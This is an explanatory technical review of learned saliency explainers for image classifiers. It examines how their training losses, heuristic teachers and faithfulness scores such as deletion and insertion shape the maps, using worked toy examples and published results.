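# Surrogate objectives and heuristic teachers in trained saliency explainers for image models

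## What is a learned saliency explainer, and when is its map faithful?

An image classifier is a neural network that takes the pixels of a picture and outputs a probability for each class in a fixed list, such as "cow" or "sports car". The output doesn't include reasons for these probabilities, so researchers compute an attribution map, also known as a saliency map, which is an array of scores for how important each pixel or region is to one of the classifier's outputs. Drawn as colours over the picture, the map can expose a mistake. For example, ResNet-50, a widely used classifier, detected a cow in a photograph of several sheep. In *RISE*, Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) computed a map for "cow" that highlighted the one black sheep, and they suggested that the training data had contained few black sheep.

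A learned saliency explainer is a second neural network, trained to produce saliency maps for one particular classifier. Developers normally freeze the classifier's weights while they train the explainer. The trained explainer is fast because it maps a new picture in one forward pass, a single run from input to output. However, no collection of correct maps exists to train it on, so developers have to fit it to something else.

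### Propagation, perturbation and learned explainers

Most maps come from hand-designed methods, which fall into two families. Propagation methods build the map from signals inside the classifier. Four of them recur throughout the literature:

- Gradients: the method takes the derivative of the class score with respect to every pixel and uses its size as the pixel's importance.
- Grad-CAM: the method takes the feature maps of a late convolutional layer (coarse grids that record where learned patterns occur), weights each by the average gradient of the class score over it, and adds them up.
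- Integrated gradients: the method averages the gradients along a straight path from a reference image, often a black one, to the actual picture, and multiplies the average by the difference between the two, pixel by pixel.
- Layer-wise relevance propagation: the method passes the class score back through the network layer by layer, dividing each neuron's share among its inputs by a rule that conserves the total.

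Perturbation methods alter the picture and record how the output changes. Occlusion slides a patch across the picture and notes how far the class probability falls at each position. RISE covers the picture with random masks and gives each pixel the average class probability over the masks that left it visible. In symbols, with $f$ the class probability, $I$ the picture, $M$ a random mask of ones and zeros and $\odot$ pixel-by-pixel multiplication, the importance of pixel $\lambda$ is

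$$S(\lambda) = \mathbb{E}\left[f(I \odot M) \mid M(\lambda) = 1\right].$$

These methods measure the effect of real changes to the input, and RISE needs no access to the classifier's internals. But they are slow. Petsiuk and colleagues used 4,000 masks per map for one classifier and 8,000 for ResNet-50, and each mask requires running the classifier once.

Both families depend on their designers' choices. Sarpong and Commey (2026) surveyed them in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* and concluded that no attribution method is free of assumptions. Designers must choose a reference image and a path for integrated gradients, a quantity to conserve for layer-wise relevance propagation, and a distribution of masks for RISE.

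Learned explainers form the third family. Dabkowski and Gal (2017) built an early one in *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers*. They trained a network on 250,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection sorted into 1,000 classes, to output a mask over the part of the picture that mattered to the classifier. Finding such a mask separately for each picture normally took more than 100 rounds of optimization, but their network processed more than 100 pictures a second on an ordinary graphics processor. This approach is called amortization. The developer does the heavy computation once, in training, and each later map takes little computation.

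Newer measurements show how many maps a trained explainer must produce before it saves time overall. In *Learn to Rank*, Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2026) trained an explainer for ViT-B/16, a vision transformer (a classifier that cuts the picture into square patches and processes them together). The explainer produced a map in 0.016 seconds, while Metric-Driven Attributions (MDA), a method that runs a new search for the best order of patches in each picture, took 13.6 seconds. Training the explainer took about four and a half hours on four graphics processors, and Schinagl and colleagues calculated that it makes up this time after roughly 1,200 maps when the alternative is MDA. Against two faster perturbation methods, the figure rises to about 14,000 and 19,000 maps. These thresholds are based on elapsed time. In processor-hours they would be about four times as high, because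 training used four processors and the runtime tests used only one.

The explainer's speed advantage is smaller over propagation methods, and it disappears against the fastest of them. On the same classifier, integrated gradients took 0.251 seconds because it computes many gradients for each map, but Grad-CAM took only 0.014 seconds, slightly less than the explainer. An explainer that only reproduced Grad-CAM's maps would therefore save no time here, so the reason to train one must be that it produces better maps or doesn't need access to the classifier's internals when it is used.

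### Why nobody has the correct maps

In large datasets, people have marked where the objects in photographs are, but a classifier may have used something else in the image. Dabkowski and Gal give the example of a dataset in which polar bears are the only class photographed in snow, so a classifier could label every polar bear correctly by detecting only the snow. Petsiuk and colleagues make the same point with a car on a road. If the classifier used the road as evidence for "car", a correct map marks the road, but it would score worse for doing so when compared with a hand-drawn box around the car. An explainer trained on such boxes would learn to find cars, whether or not the classifier used them.

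One could try to compute the labels by hiding every combination of regions and recording the output. ViT-B/16 divides its input into 196 patches, which gives $2^{196}$ combinations, or about $10^{59}$. Covert, Kim and colleagues (2024) note in *Stochastic Amortization* that several attribution methods with exact mathematical definitions, including the Shapley values of game theory, require computation that grows exponentially with the number of regions, so training on exact labels is often infeasible.

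Even with unlimited computing power, there is no single correct saliency map to compute until someone chooses the question it should answer. Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking Saliency Maps* that the field has never agreed on that question. "Why a husky?", "why a husky and not a shih-tzu?" and "why a dog?" are different questions about the same picture. For example, fur texture may separate a husky from a shih-tzu but contribute nothing to separating a dog from a cat.

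Developers therefore train explainers on substitutes, which Schinagl and colleagues claim are usually surrogate objectives or heuristic teachers. A surrogate objective is a training loss that stands in for the quality nobody can measure directly, such as the masking loss of Dabkowski and Gal. A teacher is an existing attribution method whose maps the explainer is trained to reproduce, a process called distillation. A teacher is heuristic if, like Grad-CAM, it follows a hand-designed rule and does not estimate a separately defined quantity. According to Schinagl and colleagues, explainers may adopt their teachers' biases, and the surrogate objectives rest on restrictive assumptions, for instance that an image splits cleanly into signal and noise.

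The paper that makes this claim uses it to motivate a rival method, which trains on evaluation scores instead. It supports the claim with a short literature review that cites four earlier explainers. One of them estimates Shapley values, which are defined independently of the method used to compute them, so the label "heuristic" fits that explainer badly. The central questions about learned explainers are how well the claim describes the field and how much surrogate objectives and heuristic teachers distort the maps, and both answers depend on what makes a map good.

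### Faithfulness and how researchers score it

Faithfulness is the degree to which a map reflects what the classifier relied on, rather than what a person would find relevant. Elisha and colleagues add that a faithful map shows features with a real influence on the prediction and no artifacts of the explanation method. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast MRI, requires the map to identify all regions that substantially influence the output and no others.

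Agreement with human markings is different from faithfulness. In the pointing game, a common test of such agreement, a map scores a hit if its highest point lies inside a hand-drawn box around the object. A faithful map should do well on this test when the classifier relies on objects, but badly for the polar-bear classifier, which relies on snow.

Since nobody can look up what a classifier relied on, researchers test a consequence. If the highly ranked regions matter, hiding them should lower the class probability quickly, and showing only them should raise it quickly. Petsiuk and colleagues turned these two expectations into the deletion and insertion scores, now the most common measures of faithfulness for images. Let $I$ be the picture, divided into $N$ pixels or regions, and $f_t$ the probability of class $t$. Sort the regions from most to least important according to the map. Let $M^{(k)}$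 be the mask that equals one on the top $k$ regions and zero elsewhere, and let $I_0$ be the reference image, the black, grey or blurred image that supplies the replacement pixels. Then

$$I_{del}^{(k)} = I \odot (1 - M^{(k)}) + I_0 \odot M^{(k)}, \qquad I_{ins}^{(k)} = I \odot M^{(k)} + I_0 \odot (1 - M^{(k)}),$$

$$\text{deletion} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} f_t\left(I_{del}^{(k)}\right), \qquad \text{insertion} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} f_t\left(I_{ins}^{(k)}\right).$$

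The deletion score is the average class probability as regions disappear from the image, most important first, and lower is better. The insertion score is the average class probability as regions appear on the reference image in the same order, and higher is better. Both scores depend only on the order of the regions, so a map that rates one eye a thousand times as important as the rest of the face gets the same scores as a map that rates it slightly more important, if they rank the regions alike.

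### A classifier with four regions

A small invented example shows what the two scores reward. A picture of an animal has four regions: two eyes (regions 1 and 2) and two ears (regions 3 and 4). The classifier outputs 0.9 if at least one eye and at least one ear are visible, and 0.1 otherwise. The example treats hidden regions as absent and leaves the complications of the reference image for later. For each of two rankings, the table shows the visible regions and the classifier's output at each of the four steps.

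| Step $k$ | Deletion, ranking 1,2,3,4 | Insertion, ranking 1,2,3,4 | Deletion, ranking 1,3,2,4 | Insertion, ranking 1,3,2,4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 3, 4: 0.9 | 1: 0.1 | 2, 3, 4: 0.9 | 1: 0.1 |
| 2 | 3, 4: 0.1 | 1, 2: 0.1 | 2, 4: 0.9 | 1, 3: 0.9 |
| 3 | 4: 0.1 | 1, 2, 3: 0.9 | 4: 0.1 | 1, 2, 3: 0.9 |
| 4 | none: 0.1 | all: 0.9 | none: 0.1 | all: 0.9 |
| Average | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.70 |

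The ranking 1,2,3,4 scores better on deletion, because removing both eyes breaks the classification fastest. The ranking 1,3,2,4 scores better on insertion, because adding one eye and one ear establishes it fastest. Yet the four regions play equal parts in the classifier's rule, which stays the same if we swap the two eyes, swap the two ears, or exchange the eyes for the ears.

Papers often report insertion minus deletion as a single measure, as Schinagl and colleagues do. Here that difference is 0.20 for all 24 possible rankings, so it cannot distinguish between them. The 8 rankings that start with a matching pair score 0.30 for deletion and 0.50 for insertion, and the 16 that start with one eye and one ear score 0.50 and 0.70. A map that gives all four regions the same importance describes the classifier's symmetry correctly, but computing the scores requires an order, and breaking the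 ties at random gives averages of 0.43 for deletion and 0.63 for insertion. Some maps with an invented ranking therefore score better on deletion, and others score better on insertion.

The conflict comes from redundancy, since each eye can stand in for the other. Dabkowski and Gal had already distinguished the smallest region that suffices for a confident classification from the smallest region whose removal prevents one. In the toy picture, the first is one eye and one ear, and the second is both eyes or both ears, so no pair of parts meets both criteria.

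Hand-designed methods disagree on this classifier too. Occlusion hides one region at a time. The output never changes, because the other eye or ear is still visible, so occlusion assigns zero importance to every region. Read literally, its map means that nothing in the picture mattered. RISE, with each region visible half the time, gives every region 0.70. If one eye is visible, at least one ear is also visible in three cases out of four, so the average output is $0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.70$.

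Such conflicts extend beyond invented classifiers and a single pair of scores. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) defines faithfulness as the extent to which an explanation accurately represents the model's behaviour for a particular input, and proves that accepted criteria can rank the same two explanations in opposite order. Some criteria test dependence, meaning that disturbing the marked features should change the output. Others, including insertion, test retained support, meaning that the marked features should be enough to keep the output high. On this account, the criteria measure different quantities, rather than one quantity with different amounts of error, because a map comes without a statement of what it is meant to show and the user has to supply one. The ranking 1,2,3,4 is more useful to a developer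 who wants to know which part of a picture to cover to break a classification, while 1,3,2,4 is more useful for finding the least evidence the classifier accepts.

### The reference image

In the toy example a hidden region is simply absent, but a real classifier needs a complete image, so something has to fill the region, and the fill can itself affect the prediction. Dabkowski and Gal point out that a green patch may suggest grass and so raise the probability of animals that often appear on grass. Petsiuk and colleagues noticed that an oval region revealed on a plain canvas may look like a balloon. For insertion they therefore started from a blurred copy of the image, which avoids sharp edges where the regions appear. For deletion they used a constant colour, because a good classifier can often fill in a small blurred patch from its surroundings. *From Baselines to Transport Geodesics*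 (2026) likewise notes that black replacement can create unnatural patches, while blur can preserve the image's coarse content but still shifts it away from ordinary photographs.

The choice affects which method scores best. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) scored more than 15 attribution methods on over 2,000 ImageNet pictures, varying only the reference image, and the deletion ranking of the methods changed. They show the same effect in a linear model, $f(x) = \sum_i w_i x_i + b$. Setting pixel $i$ to zero changes the output by $w_i x_i$, and they prove that integrated gradients, RISE and occlusion then achieve the best possible deletion score. If the test instead adds random noise to the pixel, the change depends on $w_i$ but not on $x_i$, and in their analysis the plain gradient becomes optimal for the same model.

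Insertion rankings looked steadier in their experiments, but the reason is not reassuring: about 80% of the insertion score came from images far outside the distribution the classifier had learned from. Insertion starts from an image made entirely of replacement pixels, so a method can score well by reaching images more like the training data in few steps. Deletion starts from the real photograph and gets most of its score from fairly normal images. None of the usual reference images both removed the information and kept the picture normal. Picard and colleagues propose constructing one that does for each classifier, by optimizing an image until the activations feeding the classifier's last layer are close to zero.

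How much the choice of reference image matters varies from study to study. Elisha and colleagues replaced black pixels with blur and noise in their own perturbation tests, which use different formulas, and found the same trends each time. In the detailed results of Schinagl and colleagues, the choice changed which method scored higher on insertion. MDA beat their explainer by 0.577 to 0.569 with a black reference image, but the explainer led by 0.666 to 0.656 with a blurred one. Gaps this small can still decide which method a paper calls the best. In their main comparison, Schinagl and colleagues average over several reference images, which makes the result less dependent on any one of them but doesn't establish that any of them represents absence.

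### Three sources of error

A learned explainer adds a layer to these problems, because its map can differ from the wanted one for reasons that have nothing to do with how anyone evaluates it. For an explainer trained on labels, the total error splits into parts. Let $a^*(x)$ be the map that would answer the user's question about picture $x$, $t(x)$ the target that the developer has chosen, $s(x)$ the training label actually computed, with $\mathbb{E}[s(x)]$ its average over repeated computations, and $a_\theta(x)$ the explainer's output. Then

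$$a_\theta(x) - a^*(x) = \underbrace{t(x) - a^*(x)}_{\text{choice of target}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[s(x)] - t(x)}_{\text{systematic error in the signal}} + \underbrace{a_\theta(x) - \mathbb{E}[s(x)]}_{\text{imperfect fit}}.$$

By choosing the target, the developer decides what the map should show. For the four-region classifier, an explainer trained with the deletion score as its target will rank the two eyes, or the two ears, highest, while one trained with the insertion score will rank an eye and an ear highest. Either explainer may meet its target exactly and still mislead a user who wanted to know what the other score measures.

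The training signal contains error when the labels or the loss only approximate the target. Suppose the target is the RISE map with its even 0.70, and the developer estimates it from just two random masks, one that shows regions 1 and 3 and one that shows regions 1 and 2. The estimate is 1.0, 0.1, 0.9 and 0 for the four regions. That is badly wrong for this picture, but the errors average to zero over many draws of the masks. Other errors do not average out. If the classifier responds to a black patch over an ear as if it were an ear, its output depends on the eyes alone, and RISE gives the eyes 0.9 and the ears 0.7 however many masks it uses. Covert and colleagues proved that when an explainer is trained on such labels, random noise slows training, while systematic bias leaves an error that no amount of training removes.

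The black patch also shows that the border between target and signal can depend on the developer's intention. The uneven map is correct if the developer wants to know how the classifier responds to black patches, but biased if black was supposed to mean "nothing there". Shanklin and colleagues allow both readings of the reference image, depending on the setting and the method.

Imperfect fit is a familiar problem in machine learning. A network that is too small, or trained on too few pictures, may output 0.70 for the eyes and 0.55 for ears that hang down. More data or a larger network can fix this, and the loss on unseen pictures can partly reveal it. That loss cannot reveal a poor choice of target or a bias that affects every label alike. An explainer that copied Grad-CAM exactly would have a perfect distillation loss, but its maps would be only as faithful as Grad-CAM's.

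## What do explainers optimize when they have no teacher?

An explainer without a teacher learns from the classifier's responses to masked pictures. At each training step, the explainer outputs a mask, the training program covers the unselected part of the picture, and the frozen classifier processes what is left. The program computes a loss from the classifier's output and backpropagates it through the classifier to update the explainer's weights. This requires no correct saliency maps, but the developer has to define a good mask in the loss function. Most developers have combined the same few loss terms, each of which assumes something about how classifiers use evidence.

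### Four terms

Dabkowski and Gal set an objective that later explainers followed. They wanted one small region that is enough for the classification and whose removal prevents it. They required both because the smallest sufficient region alone can tell a person very little. In a photograph of several seals, that region showed only one seal, including parts of its face with whiskers. The classifier was over 90% confident, but Dabkowski and Gal thought even a human would find the preserved image hard to recognize.

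Let $M$ be a mask with values between 0 and 1, and let $I_M = I \odot M + I_0 \odot (1-M)$ be the picture with the reference image in place of the unselected part. In the opposite picture, $I_{1-M}$, the reference image replaces the selected part instead. Their loss for class $t$ is

$$L(M) = \underbrace{-\log f_t(I_M)}_{\text{visible part}} + \underbrace{\lambda_1 f_t(I_{1-M})^{\lambda_2}}_{\text{hidden part}} + \underbrace{\lambda_3 \overline{M}}_{\text{area}} + \underbrace{\lambda_4 TV(M)}_{\text{smoothness}}.$$

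The first term falls as the class probability on the visible part rises. The second rises with the class probability on the hidden part, and an exponent below 1 (here 0.3) maintains the incentive to reduce that probability when it is already small. The third is the average mask value. The fourth, total variation, sums the squared differences between neighbouring mask values, so it is low for smooth masks.

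The visible-part term assumes that if part of an image is enough to produce the class on its own, the classifier used that part in the full image. The hidden-part term assumes that some region contains the evidence, so covering it lowers the class probability. This second assumption can fail when a classifier recognizes a class by the absence of something. If an X-ray classifier outputs "healthy" because it finds no fracture, covering parts of the bone may leave the score unchanged, in which case no mask satisfies the term.

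Their explainer takes a class as a second input, so one network can produce maps for every class. When they always supplied the true class, the explainer ignored this input and marked the dominant object. So they supplied a wrong class 30% of the time and, in those cases, applied only the area penalty, which the explainer can lower only by outputting an empty mask. This solved the problem, but it assumes that the classifier finds no evidence for an absent class. For the photograph of sheep in which ResNet-50 detected a cow, the rule would push the "cow" map towards empty, even though a developer would want to see that map.

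### What the area penalty leaves out

The four-region classifier from the previous section, which needs at least one eye and one ear, shows what these terms select. The first objective is the visible-part term plus the fraction of the picture kept, with an area weight of 1. The second adds a penalty of $-\log(1-p)$, where $p$ is the classifier's output on the hidden part.

| Regions kept | Output, visible part | Output, hidden part | Visible part + area | With hidden-part penalty |
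|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 0.9 | 2.303 | 4.605 |
| One eye | 0.1 | 0.9 | 2.553 | 4.855 |
| Both eyes | 0.1 | 0.1 | 2.803 | 2.908 |
| One eye, one ear | 0.9 | 0.9 | **0.605** | 2.908 |
| Any three | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.855 | **0.961** |
| All four | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.105 | 1.211 |

The first loss is lowest for one eye and one ear. The hidden-part penalty raises the loss for that choice because the other eye and ear still produce a score of 0.9, so three regions become optimal. Three regions are also optimal under Dabkowski and Gal's version of the penalty, with their weight of 5 and exponent of 0.3. Yet the classifier uses all four regions equally, so both optima omit at least one region that matters as much as those they keep.

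Tuning the area weight doesn't help. Dropping one region from the full mask reduces the area without lowering the score, so the full mask is never optimal at any positive weight. Above a weight of about 4.4, the empty mask minimizes the first loss. Four different pairs of regions also tie at 0.605, so an explainer could select the left eye and left ear in every picture. A user might then conclude that the classifier ignores the right side of faces, when the bias is in the explainer. Dabkowski and Gal conceded that their explainer might have biases and left them for later study.

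Schinagl and colleagues object that some self-supervised explainers assume that a small, separable subset of features carries the predictive signal. As the toy example shows, minimizing the loss produces a small region whether or not the classifier relies on one, so a small mask is poor evidence that it does.

### Why developers make masks smooth

Without a smoothness term, a mask can change the prediction by adding a pattern of its own. Dabkowski and Gal show a mask with almost invisible variations that stopped a classifier from recognizing a tabby cat. Such a mask scores well on the hidden-part term but doesn't show where the cat is.

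They took several precautions besides total variation. For each masked picture they drew a new reference image, half the time a strongly blurred copy and half the time a random colour with noise, so that the explainer couldn't adapt to one kind of replacement. They also argued that amortization helps, because a network has to find a rule that works across the training set, while a search that fits one mask to one picture can exploit that picture's quirks. With GoogLeNet as the classifier, their explainer's localization error (the share of boxes that overlap too little with the hand-drawn box) was 36.9%, against 43.1% for a per-image search. However, the per-image search optimized only the hidden part, so the gap doesn't isolate the effect of amortization.

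*Explaining Image Classifiers with Multiscale Directional Image Representation* (Kolek, Windesheim and colleagues, 2022) measured the artifacts in masks optimized one picture at a time, by counting edges that appear in the masked picture but not in the original, for 500 ImageNet pictures. Unsmoothed masks produced very many such edges, and one created an artificial barn on a photograph of a barn. Smooth masks produced almost none, but they couldn't separate a fine relevant pattern from irrelevant detail next to it. Kolek and colleagues instead masked the components of a transform that represents edges and textures at different scales and directions. Their method could keep a harp and remove most of the child playing it, and it retained more class probability for the amount of image information it kept. It was five times slower than smooth pixel masks.

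The smoothness term thus assumes that evidence comes in compact patches, and it fails for thin structures, fine textures and overlapping patterns. It can also change a map for reasons unrelated to the classifier. For example, suppose the ears are above the eyes in the toy picture, and each border between a kept region and a hidden neighbour adds 0.1 to the first loss. An eye and the ear above it have two such borders and a loss of 0.805, while an eye and the opposite ear have four and a loss of 1.005, even though the classifier treats the two pairs alike. If each border adds more than 0.25, the full mask becomes optimal because it has no borders, and it is only by coincidence that this is the right answer.

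Recent work also defends smoothness because it makes masks easier to read. *EXP-CAM* (2025) says total variation isn't strictly necessary for a minimal mask, but adds it because an area penalty alone often leaves scattered speckles, which are harder to interpret. A second penalty, $\|m - m^2\|_1$, pushes every mask value towards 0 or 1 to give sharp boundaries. This assumes that pixels are either signal or noise, and it removes any difference between strong and weak evidence. *EXP-CAM* and *Activation Matching for Explanation Generation* (2025) both fill the hidden part with random values and penalize changes in the predicted class. The latter's stated reason is that a small mask isn't necessarily sufficient.

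### One mask for every class

Stalder, Perraudin and colleagues (2022), in *What You See is What You Classify*, adapted the approach to photographs with several kinds of objects. Their explainer outputs one mask per class in a single pass. During training, they merge the masks of all classes present into a target mask $m$, taking the highest value at each pixel, and the masks of all absent classes into a non-target mask $n$. At test time, they can use each class's mask separately.

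The loss again has four terms. The first is binary cross-entropy on the picture under the target mask. With $C$ classes, $Y$ the set of classes present and $p_c$ the classifier's probability for class $c$, it is

$$\mathcal{L}_c = -\frac{1}{C}\left[\sum_{c \in Y}\log p_c + \sum_{c \notin Y}\log(1-p_c)\right].$$

Stalder and colleagues reason that a model should be able to decide correctly from the relevant parts of the image alone. They chose a separate yes-or-no term for each class so that several masks can be active at once and the explainer can learn which classes occur together.

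The second term applies to the complement, the picture with the target mask's regions blacked out. If $\tilde p_c$ is the probability of class $c$ there, the term is $\mathcal{L}_e = \frac{1}{C}\sum_c \tilde p_c \log \tilde p_c$, the negative entropy of the output divided by the number of classes $C$. It is lowest when the probabilities are spread evenly, which Stalder and colleagues take as a sign that no discriminative cue remains. This assumption fails completely in a two-class version of the toy example. Outputs of 0.9 and 0.1 have the same entropy, 0.325, so the term has the same value whether the hidden part is full of evidence or empty. With ten classes and the remaining probability spread evenly, the entropies are 0.545 and 2.303, and the term works as intended.

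Both terms favour a mask that keeps the whole picture, because in Stalder and colleagues' formula a mask of ones leaves an empty complement and satisfies both. *What You Read is What You Classify* (2026), which applies the loss to text, instead describes the entropy term as pushing towards a mask that hides everything. In Stalder's formula, only the third term, area, favours a smaller mask. It adds the average values of $m$ and $n$ to a penalty that applies only when the mask of a class present in the picture falls outside a chosen range of sizes. The program computes this penalty by sorting the mask's values from high to low. If the range is 5% to 40% and the picture has 100 pixels, the five highest values should be 1 and the 60 lowest should be 0, while the 35 in between don't affect the penalty. The range allows for objects of different sizes, but it also sets a minimum size for every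 mask, so a classifier that recognizes a ship by a flag covering 1% of the picture will get a mask larger than the flag.

The fourth term is total variation, computed with absolute rather than squared differences. A jump from 0 to 1 then adds the same penalty whether it happens in one step or ten, whereas with squared differences the penalty for a single step is ten times as large. The absolute version therefore allows sharp outlines, and Stalder and colleagues report that their masks are effectively binary, which means the masks mark a region but barely rank the pixels inside it.

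Stalder and colleagues use the dataset's labels, not the classifier's predictions, to decide which classes are present during training. They wanted sensible masks even for objects the classifier misses, and using predictions would have required a threshold. They assume the classifier performs very well on its training images, so labels and predictions seldom differ there. Where they do differ, the loss rewards masks for the labeled class, which could itself make the explanations less faithful to the classifier.

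### Results on VOC and COCO

Stalder and colleagues trained explainers for two classifiers, VGG-16 and ResNet-50, on the photo datasets VOC-2007 and COCO-2014. They trained the explainer network from scratch because the usual pretrained version had learned from hand-drawn object outlines. To test whether the masks were specific to a class, they took VOC test pictures containing one of five classes, masked them, and recorded VGG-16's average percentage score for that class.

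| Pictures containing | Unmasked | Explainer's mask for that class | Grad-CAM's mask for that class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle | 20.6 | 15.3 | 16.1 |
| Car | 70.5 | 62.9 | 50.2 |
| Cat | 72.8 | 60.6 | 43.7 |
| Dog | 58.0 | 57.6 | 41.9 |
| Person | 69.4 | 71.0 | 56.4 |

Grad-CAM did slightly better on bottles, which are hard for VGG-16 to detect, and the explainer did better on the other four classes. The explainer's masks also differed by class. When its dog mask was applied to a cat picture, the cat score fell to 6.3, compared with 9.0 for Grad-CAM's dog mask and 41.9 for RISE's. With an explainer trained on Dabkowski and Gal's loss, the cat score was 72.6 under the cat mask, almost the unmasked value, but it was still 59.2 under the dog mask. Stalder and colleagues attribute this to larger, less precise masks. They used that loss in their own network because the original network didn't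 suit pictures with several classes, so the result may partly reflect the adaptation.

The comparison with Grad-CAM favors the explainer, which was trained to maximize class scores on masked images, whereas Grad-CAM was not. Each reported number is also an average over nine cut-offs, from 0.1 to 0.9. A nearly binary mask keeps about the same region at every cut-off, but a graded Grad-CAM map shrinks to its peak at high cut-offs, which lowers its score. Comparing the methods at equal area would separate the effect of which region they choose from the effect of its size.

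In a second test, Stalder and colleagues compared the combined masks with hand-drawn outlines of the objects. The table shows pixel accuracy in per cent (higher is better), then a saliency metric adapted from Dabkowski and Gal (lower is better). The metric is the logarithm of the mask's area, with areas below 5% counted as 5%, minus the logarithm of the class score on the masked picture. iGOS++ is a per-image method that searches for a mask by balancing preservation against removal.

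| Dataset and classifier | Empty mask | Grad-CAM | iGOS++ | Explainer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOC, VGG-16 | 66.3 / −0.85 | 70.5 / −1.41 | 70.2 / −1.88 | 74.6 / −1.32 |
| VOC, ResNet-50 | 66.3 / −0.67 | 68.5 / −1.29 | 69.2 / −1.92 | 73.6 / −1.33 |
| COCO, VGG-16 | 70.4 / −0.10 | 66.3 / −0.67 | 68.7 / −1.12 | 69.9 / −0.51 |
| COCO, ResNet-50 | 70.4 / 0.20 | 67.3 / −0.66 | 69.6 / −1.19 | 65.3 / −0.64 |

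The explainer had the highest accuracy of the attribution methods in three of the four settings. The exception was COCO with ResNet-50, where Grad-CAM and iGOS++ were both more accurate. On the saliency metric, iGOS++ did best in all four settings, and Grad-CAM did better than the explainer in three. Stalder and colleagues reply that this metric favours very small masks, while their masks should also include regions of lower but still significant importance. The toy example shows that the area penalty works against that aim.

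The empty mask, a useful check on both measures, had higher pixel accuracy on COCO than any of the methods because objects fill only about 30% of the average picture. For VGG-16 on VOC, it also beat RISE on the saliency metric, since these classifiers give relatively high scores to all classes on a completely black picture. Stalder and colleagues acknowledge that a correct attribution may cover only part of an object, such as the face, but argue that the measures provide a standardized assessment when considered together.

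A developer can learn more from individual maps. The explainer included the tracks in its mask for "train", and the other methods also marked them as important, so VGG-16 probably uses tracks as evidence. For some animals, the mask covered mainly the head. Stalder and colleagues suggest this is because most training pictures show animals' heads unobstructed. The head may instead be the smallest region that provides sufficient evidence, in which case the classifier may also use the body.

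After up to 12 hours of training, the explainer masked 210 VOC images for VGG-16 in 8 seconds, compared with 11 seconds for Grad-CAM and almost three hours for iGOS++. Stalder and colleagues say it works without access to the classifier's internals. This is true only after training, because training sends gradients through the classifier.

### Choosing a fixed number of patches

*Learning to Explain* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2018) replaced the area penalty with a fixed number of patches, $k$. Its explainer, L2X, selects those patches from each picture to maximize the mutual information $I(X_S;Y)$ between the selected patches $X_S$ and the class $Y$ drawn from the classifier's output probabilities. Mutual information is the amount by which seeing $X_S$ reduces uncertainty about $Y$, and here it equals $\mathbb{E}[\log P(Y \mid X_S)]$ plus a constant that doesn't depend on the explainer.

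The difficulty is $P(Y \mid X_S)$, which would require averaging the classifier's output over all the pictures that share the visible patches. Chen and colleagues train a masked-input model $q$ to approximate it, and use the inequality

$$\mathbb{E}[\log P(Y \mid X_S)] \geq \mathbb{E}[\log q(Y \mid X_S)],$$

with equality only if $q$ matches $P$. They train the explainer and $q$ together to raise the right-hand side. Suppose the visible patches leave true probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 for two classes. The left-hand side is then −0.325, but if $q$ outputs 0.6 and 0.4, the right-hand side is −0.551. A low value can therefore mean that the patches are uninformative or that $q$ hasn't learned to interpret them.

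Selecting patches is an all-or-nothing step without a useful gradient. Chen and colleagues approximate it by adding random noise to the explainer's scores and passing them through a steep softmax, which turns them into weights that add up to 1 and puts almost all the weight on one patch. They do this $k$ times and keep each patch's largest weight. After training, they drop the noise and select the $k$ patches with the highest scores. Because the gradients pass through $q$, the method needs only the classifier's outputs, even during training.

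In its image test, L2X explained a classifier that separates handwritten threes from eights with 99.7% accuracy. L2X chose 4 of 49 patches for each image, and the classifier's prediction from those patches alone matched its original prediction for 95.8% of the test images. The test is easy because hidden patches turn black, the colour of the background. The classifier cannot distinguish a hidden patch from a visible empty one, so the result does not show whether the classifier relies on the absence of strokes, which is what separates a three from an eight.

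A fixed $k$ assumes that every picture needs the same amount of evidence. If one patch is enough to identify the class, the map includes $k-1$ others of little importance, and if the evidence is spread over ten patches, a map with four omits most of it. Chen and colleagues let the user choose $k$. According to *Explaining by Removing* (2020), the information-theoretic reading holds only when the classifier outputs the exact class probabilities given the full picture and $q$ outputs them given the visible part. Joint training can also cause label leakage, since $q$ can learn to infer the class from the position of the patches.

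### Which terms improve the maps

In *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Map Methods for Model Interpretability*, Phang, Park and Geras (2020) trained explainers, changing one design choice at a time. Their explainer takes activations from inside ResNet-50 as input, but no class label, because users often want an explanation when they don't know the true class. The table shows their ImageNet results for a frozen classifier. Pixel average precision measures agreement with hand-drawn object outlines in another dataset, and higher is better.

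| Training objective | Average mask value (%) | Localization error (%) | Pixel average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible part: raise the class score | 11.2 | 39.8 | 55.8 |
| Hidden part: raise the entropy | 57.8 | 39.7 | 47.9 |
| Hidden part: lower the class score | 33.6 | 41.2 | 64.2 |
| Visible score and hidden entropy | 35.5 | 35.7 | 57.3 |
| Visible score and hidden score | 11.6 | 38.0 | 55.0 |

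As in the toy example, the mask is small when it marks a sufficient region and large when it marks a region whose removal destroys the evidence. Phang and colleagues tuned the area and smoothness weights separately for each objective, so the mask sizes also reflect that tuning.

They recommend combining the visible score with the hidden entropy. This combination had the lowest localization error, the measure they used to select models. Lowering the hidden part's class score had the worst localization error of the five objectives but by far the best pixel average precision. The recommendation therefore depends on the choice of measure, and both measures compare maps with objects rather than with what the classifier used.

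More elaborate additions helped little or increased the localization error. Filling the hidden part with blur left the error almost unchanged (36.2% against 36.1%), and two networks that paint in plausible content raised it to more than 39%. Forcing the mask to be binary as well raised it to 42.9%. Giving the explainer only the classifier's last two blocks of layers, instead of all five, raised the error only from 35.7% to 36.1%.

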